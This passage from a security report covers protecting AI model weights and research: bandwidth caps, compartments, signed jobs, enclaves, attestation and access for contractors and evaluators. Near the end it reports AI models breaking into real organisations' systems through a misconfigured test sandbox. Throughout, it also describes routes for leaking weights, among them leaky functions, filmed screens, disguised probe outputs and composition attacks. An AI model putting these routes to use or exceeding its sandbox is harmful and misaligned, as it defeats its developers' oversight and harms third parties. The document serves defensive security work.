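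Researchers outside the enclave who use a model inside it also need outbound bandwidth for its answers. At four bytes per token and 50 tokens per second, one answer uses 1.6 kilobits per second, ignoring network overhead. The 0.5-megabit cap allows about 310 answers at once, and the 32-kilobit cap allows 20.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay under the cap. An organisation can put systems that exchange a lot of data inside the enclave, combine results there before sending them out, or remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. A powerful model in the enclave could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside would run the experiment.

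Moving a two-terabyte checkpoint to another site at 0.5 megabits per second would take a year, so the draft requires staff to carry anything too large for the cap on encrypted physical media. The cap also rules out the constant exchange of large updates between sites that training across several data centres normally depends on. Thiergart and colleagues offer daily synchronisation by physical media as a speculative alternative for some reinforcement learning, but they admit that distributed training may prove infeasible under the rule and list this as an open question. Carrying disks also brings back the problem the cap was meant to solve, because a disk holding the weights can go missing in an afternoon, so the disk and its key need safeguards as strong as those for the enclave.

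The cap should apply to the total outbound rate across all connections. If each of twenty connections has its own limit of 0.5 megabits per second, together they can carry 10 megabits per second, and the copying time is back to 18.5 days. The total must also include less obvious routes, such as backups, monitoring data, the out-of-band network and session recordings that a broker moves to an outside store.

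A strict per-second limit can be needlessly annoying. At 0.5 megabits per second, an engineer who needs a one-gigabyte performance trace would wait almost four and a half hours for it, and no one else could send data out during that time. A daily allowance of 5.4 gigabytes permits the same total over a year and lets the engineer get the file in a minute. But software has to keep the count, and an intruder may be able to alter that software. For a weight enclave, I expect most security teams would prefer the slower per-second limit, enforced in hardware, and keep the traces inside.

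### Lists of allowed destinations

A destination list names the outside systems that the cluster may contact, and a firewall blocks connections to any others. A cap limits how much data can leave, whatever the destination. The two controls fail in different circumstances, so an organisation with the resources should use both.

A list of approved destinations can block a file too small for any practical cap to stop, but only if the thief tries to send it to a destination that isn't on the list. If the cluster may upload to an outside storage service at 10 gigabits per second, a thief with access to that service can copy data at that full speed unless a cap limits it.

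Ding's case shows a common weakness in such lists. He sent the files to a personal account on Google Cloud, his employer's own product, so a rule that allowed all traffic to Google Cloud would have let them through. A useful list has to name particular accounts or storage buckets, not just providers or web addresses, and a proxy has to check which account or bucket each request is for.

Services that accept uploads from anyone call for the same caution, even when engineers use them only for downloads. For example, training jobs often download public software packages. The organisation can copy approved packages to an internal server and let jobs fetch them from there, so the public site can be removed from the list of allowed destinations.

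Thiergart and colleagues prohibit all external network connections from the SL5 network, which leaves its list of allowed outbound connections empty, and place the weight enclaves behind a further boundary inside that network. Most training organisations aren't ready for that. Their lists tend to grow because every new tool adds an entry and nobody is responsible for removing old ones. An expiry date on each entry would help, for the same reason it helps with access grants.

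### Why small files get through

A cap on outbound data protects logs much less than it protects weights. At 0.5 megabits per second, 100 megabytes of logs can be copied out in about 27 minutes. The full checkpoint takes the same time at 10 gigabits per second, since both the file and the speed are 20,000 times larger.

Lowering the cap further isn't practical. To make 100 megabytes take a year to send, the organisation would need a limit of 25 bits per second, or about three characters of text a second, which is too slow for anyone to repair a cluster.

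Documents are smaller still. If a page holds 3 kilobytes of plain text, the two thousand pages in the Ding case come to about 6 megabytes, which would take about a minute and a half to send under a cap of 0.5 megabits per second. Diagrams would make the real files larger, but probably not enough for the cap to matter over the eleven months he took.

Logs need protection because credentials can leak into them, and because the settings and measurements from a series of training runs can reveal which methods a company tried and which worked. The simplest precaution is to keep the detailed logs inside the enclave and send out only summaries, such as one line per hour showing that the run is healthy. Deleting old logs on a schedule also reduces what a thief can find, but it makes it harder for researchers to compare this year's run with last year's.

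Some knowledge can leak without passing over a network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that valuable techniques lack the natural "size defense" that weights have. Participants in their workshop said that even the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

A stolen technique can also remain useful for longer than a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication could have improved every model they trained afterwards, though the theft would not have given them a model to run. They would still have needed computing power, data and skilled staff, so the technique would have been worth far more to a rival laboratory than to a criminal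 gang, unless the gang could sell it.

### Dividing knowledge into compartments

If an organisation can't stop a small secret from leaving, it can limit how many secrets any one person can take. Compartmentalization does this by dividing sensitive knowledge into groups and giving people access only to the groups they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle of their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5.

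The levels use the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights, and each includes everything in the levels below it. An organisation can aim for different levels for different assets. For example, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights than its techniques, it can aim for level 4 for the weights and ISL2 for the techniques.

| Level | Intended to stop | How the organisation separates knowledge |
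|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | No compartments; ordinary good security |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it, mostly by custom and managers' judgement |
| ISL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Documented compartments with codewords and separate confidentiality agreements; software enforces access and monitors transfers |
| ISL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; the operating system tracks sensitive files and blocks unauthorised copies |
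| ISL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Physically isolated compartments; staff in the most sensitive ones work in only one; two people supervise each transfer on physical media |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add just-in-time privileged access at ISL3, along with 36 other measures. These include bans on personal devices and removable storage, controls on copying text and capturing screens, and software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff. They therefore treat time-limited access as a small part of what an organisation needs to protect itself against an insider.

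In an example used to illustrate the levels, an invented company's training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a model. Dr. Chen, a researcher on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. With no protection, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the systems are better secured, but she can still read all the training team's files, and so can an intruder who steals any employee's account.

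At ISL2, she has to ask through her manager, and the training team's leader sends a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe. At ISL3, someone cleared for the recipe's compartment prepares the summary, and it goes through a channel that logs the transfer. Monitoring software also raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. An intruder who takes over the data team's systems at ISL3 gets the summary but not the recipe.

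The example is persuasive because Dr. Chen can do her job in every version and never needs the recipe. Many requests for access to a training cluster are probably similar, with an engineer asking to read a whole log or configuration file to learn one number. A colleague or a reporting tool could supply that number instead, so nobody would have to approve a grant and the engineer would have no file to copy.

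Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect compartments to cause little disruption at ISL1 and ISL2, noticeable constraints at ISL3, and major changes to how the organisation works at ISL4 and ISL5. The 20 experts they consulted agreed that compartments were essential but disagreed about measures that would damage productivity and collaboration, mostly over whether the protection was worth the damage in a particular organisation. There is little hard evidence on this, since the levels rest heavily on expert judgement and nobody has measured how many thefts each one prevents. ISL2 still seems an easy decision, because it requires little more than a change of habit.

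ISL5 is much harder to justify for research. Good ideas often come from combining work in several areas, which people can't do under a rule that confines them to one compartment.

Cluster administrators are hard to confine to one compartment because they work for every team and can usually read what each team's jobs read. If the same six engineers repair all the nodes, they may be able to see into every compartment, however carefully the organisation has separated its researchers. At ISL4, the operating system or the software beneath it enforces the boundaries, so even a privileged user in one compartment can't read another compartment's files or inspect its running programs.

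An organisation below that level can get part of the benefit by reserving nodes for one compartment at a time and wiping them before another compartment uses them. Each grant should specify both the compartment and the node, and the approval service should count how many compartments each person has entered over the past year. Ding's files covered seven categories of trade secrets. If his job required only two or three of them, compartments would have blocked his access to the rest, and any request for them might have prompted questions long before December 2023.

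## Letting staff work on model weights without being able to copy them

At the stricter compartment levels, the operating system stops even an administrator from reading another team's files. An organisation can protect model weights in the same way by letting only approved programs read them, while staff send in work and receive results. Security then depends much less on the honesty of staff, because they never have the weights to copy.

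RAND introduces this at SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, where authorised staff may reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard. The reasoning is that most uses of a model do not require free read access to all its weights. There are several ways to do it, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Option | How staff work | Who might still copy the weights |
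|---|---|---|
| Managed interface | Call a fixed set of functions | Server administrators, or anyone who finds a function that leaks |
| Locked-down terminal | Use remote machines through a laptop that can't save files | Server administrators, or anyone who films the screen |
| Reviewed and signed jobs | Submit programs that run only after approval | Server administrators, or an author whose reviewer misses something |
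| Weight enclave | Submit signed programs to an isolated network | Someone with physical access to the machines |
| Accelerators that hide the weights from their own servers | The same, on special hardware | Someone who can attack the chip itself, or get a leaking program approved |

An organisation can combine these, and the last two depend on signed jobs anyway.

### Managed interfaces

The simplest change is to give staff functions to call instead of letting them download checkpoints. For querying a model, RAND suggests an interface that accepts only text and returns only tokens or the model's scores for possible next tokens.

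Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new purpose, needs more access. RAND suggests giving trusted researchers two functions. The first runs the model forwards on input vectors the researcher supplies and returns the final layer's outputs. The second runs the model backwards. It takes gradients for the final layer, which show how the error would change if each output changed slightly, and returns the matching gradients for the inputs. The researcher can use these to keep adjusting the inputs until the error falls, without receiving any weights.

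The security team has to check every function for leaks, including some that are easy to miss. For example, a function that returns one weight could leak an entire model if someone called it a trillion times. RAND also warns against letting engineers supply their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors, because an engineer could write one that returns a weight as the score.

A research tool that feeds a chosen input to a single layer has the same problem. Much of a layer's work is multiplying its input by a matrix of weights. If the matrix has rows (2, 7) and (4, 1), the input (1, 0) produces (2, 4), which is the first column. The input (0, 1) produces the second column, so the researcher now has the whole matrix.

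For research that doesn't fit any fixed list of functions, RAND suggests letting researchers run any code near the weights but limiting their output, for example to one gigabyte a month each. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per weight, which still gives decent performance, takes up 500 gigabytes, so one researcher would need about 42 years to extract it. But an intruder who controlled 50 accounts would need only ten months. RAND also suggests a combined limit of less than 1% of the weights' size per year, which would prevent this. For a two-terabyte checkpoint, that limit would leave each of the 50 researchers about 33 megabytes a month, plenty for charts and summaries but not for raw measurements.

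### Locked-down terminals and secure rooms

A locked-down terminal lets the researcher work freely on a remote machine but restricts what data reaches the terminal. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose laptops with no USB, printer or display connections, and an operating system that does little more than log the user in and connect to the company's research system. The company can also lock a terminal remotely if its user behaves oddly.

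Volkov and colleagues describe this as limiting data to human speed, because the data leaves only through the screen. However, a phone can record a screen much faster than a person can read it. If a program displays the weights as a grid of black and white squares, each four pixels wide, an ordinary 1920 × 1080 screen holds 129,600 bits. At 30 frames a second, that is 3.9 megabits per second, so someone filming continuously could copy two terabytes in about 48 days. The organisation can reduce this risk by sending only text to the terminal and keeping phones out of the room.

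A secure room goes further. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings, staff search the room for devices, and shielding blocks sound and radio signals. RAND would let engineers work freely with the weights in a room like this if the computers have no outside connections. This suits work that nobody can plan in advance, such as investigating a strange fault in a finished model. At SL3, RAND would limit this kind of access to 50 people and permission to copy the weights to 20.

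### Reviewed and signed jobs

With signed jobs, the organisation controls which programs can read the weights. An engineer writes a program, a colleague reviews it, and a signing service computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and signs the hash with a private key. Before running the program, the machine recomputes the hash and checks the signature, so it rejects the program if anyone has changed it since the review.

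The signature should cover the script, its settings and its software libraries together. If it leaves out the settings, someone could get a harmless program approved and then change which data it prints. Signing a general-purpose tool such as Python is worse, because Python will run any script it receives.

Those libraries are a big obstacle. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the strict review required at SL4, because they depend on so much other software. Securing them or building a replacement would take a lot of work. RAND also recommends waiting at least 24 hours before approving changes to the code that controls access to weights, so that an intruder who controls two employees' computers can't push one through overnight.

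### The weight enclave in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues combine signed jobs with an isolated weight enclave inside the closed SL5 network. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) take place in an enclave because they need the weights. Lower-risk models and other systems that don't need the protected weights stay outside.

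Each enclave occupies a single facility, and an organisation with several enclaves can't connect them directly over a network. Machines in the enclave run only programs on an approved list, and each program must pass testing and be signed. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there, so a researcher can't use a notebook to run a few lines at a time beside the weights. Code and requests for the model can enter the enclave, and results can leave within the outbound data cap.

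These rules would cripple research if they applied everywhere, so the wider SL5 network is less strict. People and AI models can run code on it that nobody has fully reviewed, in confined machines with limited permissions. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models do much of its research and run their experiments on this network. An experiment that only trains a small model to test an idea can run without the protected weights, so malicious code in it couldn't steal them.

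The physical rules may be harder to work under than the software rules. Every place with access to the SL5 network, including an ordinary research office, must be in a hardened room without wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and only staff at SenL-5, the level for custodians of the weights, may enter without an escort. If this rule is read literally, everyone in an office of 100 researchers would need either SenL-5 clearance or an escort.

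### An interpretability task from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model internally registers that a statement is false. She needs its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model reads. In an invented model with 100 layers, each layer produces 16,000 activations per token, stored at two bytes each. A million tokens produce

100 × 16,000 × 2 × 10⁶ = 3.2 × 10¹² bytes,

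or 3.2 terabytes, which is more than the two-terabyte checkpoint. Sending that out under a cap of 0.5 megabits per second would take more than a year and a half, so she has to analyse the activations inside the enclave. Under the draft's rules, her work might proceed like this:

1. She writes a program on the wider network that collects activations from one layer and trains a probe, a simple classifier that uses them to predict whether a statement is false. She tests it on a small, unprotected model.
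2. She submits the program, its settings and her test statements. Software screens any text from outside the organisation for content designed to attack AI systems.
3. A reviewer confirms that the program outputs only the probe and its accuracy. The program passes its tests, and the signing service signs it.
4. The program enters the enclave, where the accelerators check the signature before running it.
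5. The program trains the probe and deletes the activations.
6. The probe leaves the enclave. It consists of 16,000 numbers, or 32 kilobytes, and takes about half a second to send.

The researcher gets her answer without receiving any weights. A dishonest researcher could still write a program that replaces the probe's numbers with 16,000 stolen weights, and a reviewer who looked only at the output probably wouldn't notice. But stealing a trillion weights this way would take 62.5 million probes.

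### Confidential computing and attestation

The enclave's isolation does little against someone who administers the machines inside it, because a server's CPU normally controls the accelerators and their memory.

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The hardware creates a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the rest of the machine can't read, even with administrator rights. Data is encrypted when it enters and leaves this area. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to block the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and to encrypt the results before restoring that access.

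Before sending a decryption key to such a machine, the organisation needs evidence that the machine is genuine and running the approved software. Attestation provides this evidence. Here is the process for NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, with a key service run by the organisation:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each chip. Software, firmware and the server can never read it.
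2. As the machine starts, the accelerator and the CPU record measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and software they load.
3. The job requests the checkpoint's key. The key service replies with a new random number, so that an attacker can't reuse an old report.
4. The machine returns signed reports containing the measurements and the random number.
5. A verification service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. NVIDIA's own service checks the accelerator's report together with measurements from an AMD or Intel CPU.
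6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the checkpoint's key so that only this trusted environment can open it. The environment then decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

If an administrator has modified the software, the measurements won't match and the machine won't get the key. Matching measurements prove which software is running, but not that it is safe. A program that prints the weights will pass the check if the organisation has approved it. RAND therefore says the environment should run only audited, signed code that cannot output the weights or their key.

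RAND also recommends creating the weights' encryption key inside the trusted environment and keeping it there. This is stricter than using a key service, because there is no outside copy of the key to steal. But if the machine breaks, its encrypted copy of the weights becomes unreadable, and the organisation must reload them from another source.

### What a machine administrator can still do

An administrator can still switch the machine off, delete the encrypted files or deny a job the memory it needs. They can also see when jobs run, how much data moves and how much power the machine uses, which may reveal roughly how large a training run is. This access is enough for most repairs, including the node repairs described earlier.

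A more serious risk is what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which someone combines operations that are each authorised. For example, suppose one approved operation copies data between two areas of the accelerator's memory, and another sends the contents of the second area out as results. An administrator who controls the order of operations could copy weights into the second area and then send them out, using only operations with valid signatures.

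Thiergart and colleagues say that current products have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest having the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, they suggest merging the operations into larger programs and verifying that these can't leak data, either alone or in combination. An organisation can take this second approach without waiting for a chip maker, but it makes the programs harder to write.

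The list of approved measurements also becomes a target, because someone who can add an entry can get the key for their own program. Changes to the list therefore need the same multi-party approval as changes to the approval service.

### How the newest accelerators compare

The draft names two other gaps in commercial hardware. First, Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's trusted environment, when the accelerator should control them itself. A flaw in the CPU could therefore expose the weights on the accelerator. Second, manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop.

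NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system is in production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Its main improvement in confidential computing is scale. Blackwell systems support confidential computing across up to eight accelerators, while a Vera Rubin rack encrypts every connection among 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs, VentureBeat reports. A training run on 10,000 accelerators would still need 139 racks, so the links between racks would need protection too. NVIDIA offers separate software to encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second.

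Confidential computing still seems to depend on the CPU. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that NVIDIA credited the new CPU's confidential computing feature with making the rack-wide environment possible. NVIDIA now designs the CPU itself, so a customer has one fewer chip maker to trust, but a flaw in the CPU could still matter.

Physical attacks are also a practical concern. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes one that defeated protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Until chips can resist such attacks, the organisation needs guards, locked rooms and a rule that nobody works on the machines alone. Thiergart and colleagues also want organisations to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, by checking that the server can't read protected memory and that the chips reject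 unsigned firmware.

### Confidential computing in use

Industry interest in confidential computing is strong. More than 20 leaders and experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth in importance among possible improvements to AI security. The paper reports that Microsoft and OpenAI are working on it for Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic for AWS. Tech Edition lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's version of confidential computing.

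Most of this work concerns inference. A cloud provider may offer confidential computing even if no laboratory uses it to protect a training run. Gekker and colleagues point out that training involves equally sensitive material, including datasets, new designs and checkpoints produced by months of computing. They list designs for secure training among the work still to be done.

NVIDIA claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that a Vera Rubin rack runs nearly as fast with encryption as without it, and that customers don't have to change their code. Even a small slowdown can be expensive in a large training run. At a hypothetical price of $2 per accelerator-hour, running 10,000 accelerators for 90 days costs $43.2 million, so a 5% slowdown would add about $2.2 million. Gekker and colleagues call for rigorous performance measurements across different hardware, models and workloads. A company should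 also run its own tests before relying on a manufacturer's figure.

They also describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Organisations have to manage keys at scale, build attestation into their software release process, and find monitoring tools that work without seeing protected data. Break-ins are also harder to investigate, because the hardware prevents both dishonest administrators and the security team from reading memory.

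### The cost to research

The case for giving researchers more freedom is that they often don't know what they are looking for. They print a few numbers, notice something odd and print some more. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, break its rules because they provide full access to the weights. Volkov and colleagues argue that interpretability work is almost impossible without gradients, so an interface that returns only text would prevent much of it.

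Signed jobs can slow this work badly. If an engineer needs six ten-minute attempts to fix a program, an interactive session takes an hour. If each attempt first needs four hours of review and testing, the same fix takes 25 hours, or about three working days. Faults that appear only on the full-sized model are the worst, because testing on a small model won't reveal them. RAND accepts even more disruption at SL5, where staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical production problem.

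Researchers usually need the results of a computation on the weights, and a program can run the computation for them. For example, a managed interface can supply gradients. The interpretability researcher needed one probe, and the team could turn her program into an approved tool that accepts any layer and any set of statements. Later experiments of that kind would then need no new code review. But the tool must check its settings strictly, or someone may be able to use it to read the weights.

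This reply is convincing for routine work but less so for new kinds of research, which have no approved tool yet. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought output limits were very useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful. Volkov and colleagues leave open whether working in a secure room would cut productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten. The right decision depends heavily on which is true, so a company should try a secure room with one team before building rooms for everyone.

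Two drawbacks affect the whole company. First, the limits on training across several sites may force a company that now works that way to build one much larger data centre. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. Second, the company has to wait for hardware, because chip makers must include the security features before they finalise a design, which takes years. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

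A company can offer managed interfaces and signed jobs without new chips, and it can use its own records to decide where to start. The approval service already stores the reason for every request to use the checkpoint store. Reviewing three months of these reasons would show which requests needed the raw weights and which a simple function could have handled.

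## Access for contractors, outside evaluators and AI agents

A network supplier's engineer may need access to a training cluster to fix slow links between nodes, and an outside evaluator may need it to test a model before release. An AI agent may also request access on a person's behalf. The session broker can open a session for any of them, but the checks around it rely on information the company has only about its own staff.

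An employee usually works on a company laptop, so the broker can refuse connections from any other device. A contractor may bring a laptop that is managed by another firm or not managed at all. The company may not have assigned the contractor one of the staff sensitivity levels described earlier, and may have to rely on background checks it never saw. The personnel department tells the people who run the accounts when an employee resigns, but if a contractor's own employer dismisses them, the AI company may not find out until it receives the next invoice. The staff of outside data-centre providers raise similar problems, and experts disagree about how to treat them, as the next section explains.

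In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identify two risks that make every other threat worse, whatever the outsider's task. These are stolen credentials and access that remains active after the agreed period. Lingering access is easy to prevent but also easy to forget, because nothing breaks when an old account stays open.

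### A contractor's access from the first day to the last

Suppose the company hires the network supplier's engineer for six weeks. A sensible procedure would be:

1. **Sponsor.** An employee who needs the work done becomes the contractor's named sponsor. The sponsor confirms who the contractor is, who employs them and when the contract ends.
2. **Account.** The contractor gets an individual account and a physical security key. The account expires on the contract's end date.
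3. **Device.** The company lends the contractor a managed laptop or provides a remote desktop.
4. **Work order.** Each request names a work order, and the approval service rejects requests for nodes or dates outside it.
5. **Escort.** An employee watches the most sensitive sessions live and can end them.
6. **Removal.** On the last day, the approval service closes the account, ends open sessions and revokes any credentials still in force. The sponsor collects the laptop and the security key.

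Each contractor needs a sponsor because someone has to notice when the contractor's circumstances change. If the sponsor moves to another team, the approval service should suspend the contractor's account until another employee takes over as sponsor. The contract should also require the supplier to report the same day if the contractor leaves or changes jobs.

Suppliers often prefer one shared account so they can send whoever is free. That saves a little paperwork, but the record shows only that someone from the supplier logged in. Sharing an account also defeats the vetting, since the company may have checked one engineer and admitted another.

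A managed laptop is safer than a remote desktop opened from the contractor's own machine. The remote desktop keeps files on the company's systems, but malware on the contractor's laptop can still read the screen and type commands. For a two-day job, shipping a laptop may take longer than the work, so a remote desktop is a reasonable compromise if the contractor can't access weights or detailed logs from it.

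An escort has to understand the work, or the contractor could copy a checkpoint without the escort noticing. Escorting therefore takes an hour of a skilled employee's time for every hour the contractor works. It is often better for the employee to type while the contractor gives advice, because the contractor then needs no privileged access.

An automatic expiry date prevents short delays in closing accounts from adding up. If a company has 40 contractors on six-month contracts, 80 contracts end each year. If staff remove each account by hand, five days late on average, the delays add up to 400 days of unneeded access a year, equivalent to leaving slightly more than one account open all year. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry along with a termination checklist and a search for dormant accounts. The search is still necessary because a contractor may have a second account, perhaps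 on a test system that the approval service doesn't control.

### The Claude Mythos Preview case

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave about 40 organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences, but it did not release the model to the public. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model without permission. The group told Bloomberg that it gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Brew (2026).

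Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg's source described. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since.

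The remaining details come from an anonymous member of the group, who gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to Gizmodo. This person claimed to work for an Anthropic contractor and to have used that access to reach the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's account that the group guessed the model's online location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published the story. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group used the model for simple tasks, such as creating websites, to avoid Anthropic's attention, and that the breach may also have exposed other Anthropic models.

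A live demonstration is fairly good evidence that the group could use the model, but much weaker evidence of how they got in. The claim that they never used it for attacks rests mainly on their own word.

These reports describe use of the model and include no claim that anyone stole its weights. Cutting off access therefore works far better here than it would after a theft of weights, because the group keeps the answers it has received but can no longer run the model. A patient group could still collect enough answers to help train a model that imitates it.

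If the group's description is accurate, the contractor's permission should have listed the models the job required, and the server should have checked that permission on every request. Keeping a model's address secret is weak protection, because people reuse naming patterns and former contractors remember them. Tying the grant to a work order could also have ended the access within hours instead of weeks, if the group did depend on the contractor's account.

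Individual sponsors are impractical for a programme as large as Glasswing. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. With that many users, Anthropic has to rely on each partner to end access for people who leave. It can still require each user to have their own account and close accounts unused for a month.

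### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Outside evaluators often need deeper access than a Glasswing partner. They may want to see a model before its safeguards are in place, or examine what happens inside it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to giving evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues note that people still disagree about what this means. Their matrix shows which risks come with each kind of access. This doesn't settle the disagreement, but it helps a company respond to a request without refusing simply because it is nervous.

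An evaluator's access can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and may allow fine-tuning. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture and the training data.

The matrix then rates combinations of access type and risk. A high rating means the access is a main route for the threat, which would be much harder to carry out without it. A medium rating means the access helps significantly, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The full matrix has eight rows and eight columns. The four columns below matter most for temporary access, and a dash marks a combination Hurel and colleagues did not rate.

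| Kind of access | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | High | Medium | – |
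| Connected tools and environment | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

An evaluator studying a model's activations needs to read its internals. The matrix rates the risk of theft as high, and Hurel and colleagues match that risk with controls such as trusted execution environments, workspaces that block exports, session logs and screening of the evaluator's staff. They also suggest a contract clause requiring the evaluator to destroy data afterwards, which is worth having but can't replace blocking exports.

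An evaluator testing only whether the model refuses dangerous requests can do so by sending it queries. The main risk is that the evaluator finds a way around the safeguards, but preventing this would defeat the purpose of the test. The company can instead limit the testing period and agree in advance on how the evaluator will report findings.

Privileged access to a training cluster belongs in the last row. Hurel and colleagues consider it the hardest access to detect and revoke, which supports giving it the strictest time limits. Their medium rating for theft seems too low for an ordinary training cluster, where a node's administrator can usually read the weights. The rating makes more sense for a cluster whose hardware hides the weights from its own servers.

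The matrix's row for connected tools covers the credentials those tools use but has no rating for stolen credentials, although another table in the same paper links the two. The Google-supported project based its ratings on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to change, so a company should use the matrix as a checklist and rate its own systems.

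They assign the technical controls to the AI developer and most of the procedural and contractual controls to the developer and evaluator jointly. This division is fair because an evaluator can train its own staff but can't make the developer's credentials expire.

### Bringing evaluators inside, or trusting their systems

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

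Company hardware removes the device problem, and a team of six is small enough for each person to have a sponsor. The restriction on architecture is harder to judge. It protects valuable techniques that would fit in a short document, but a source familiar with such negotiations, quoted by CNA, says that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may therefore miss a risk.

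Unlike contractors, evaluators are also supposed to publish their conclusions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit with much narrower access, needs approval to publish. If a company could cite secrecy to block anything it disliked, it would improve security but undermine the evaluation.

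Many evaluators still work on their own systems, so an AI company's security depends partly on theirs. In February, METR (2026) described controls that resemble those of a careful AI laboratory. It checks the backgrounds of new staff, restricts most services to preapproved devices and uses a proxy that requires a token for each request to a model. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can generate or read its answers. They refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even among people who know which company made it. METR also reviews access periodically to catch anyone its normal process for leavers has missed.

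In March 2026, someone stole an API key, which programs use to call a model, from the evaluator METR and spent a substantial amount of its credit. The key worked only for public models. In May, attackers probed METR's internet-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security. A stolen key to an unreleased model would have been more serious, so an AI company should give evaluators keys that expire after each day's testing and have a spending limit.

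### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic introduced stricter rules for some outside testers after its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were supposed to work in a closed simulation, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to four groups of practices.

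The first is isolation. By default, the model runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the service that runs the model. The tester keeps the API keys outside the sandbox and checks this configuration before every evaluation. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its task.

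Before the exercise starts, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. Under close supervision and without internet access, the model tries to get out and reports any success. The tester also confirms that the exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible.

The prompt has to state which systems and actions are in scope. Anthropic wants testers to phrase the limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", rather than as factual claims, such as "there is no internet". If someone has misconfigured the sandbox, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the simulation.

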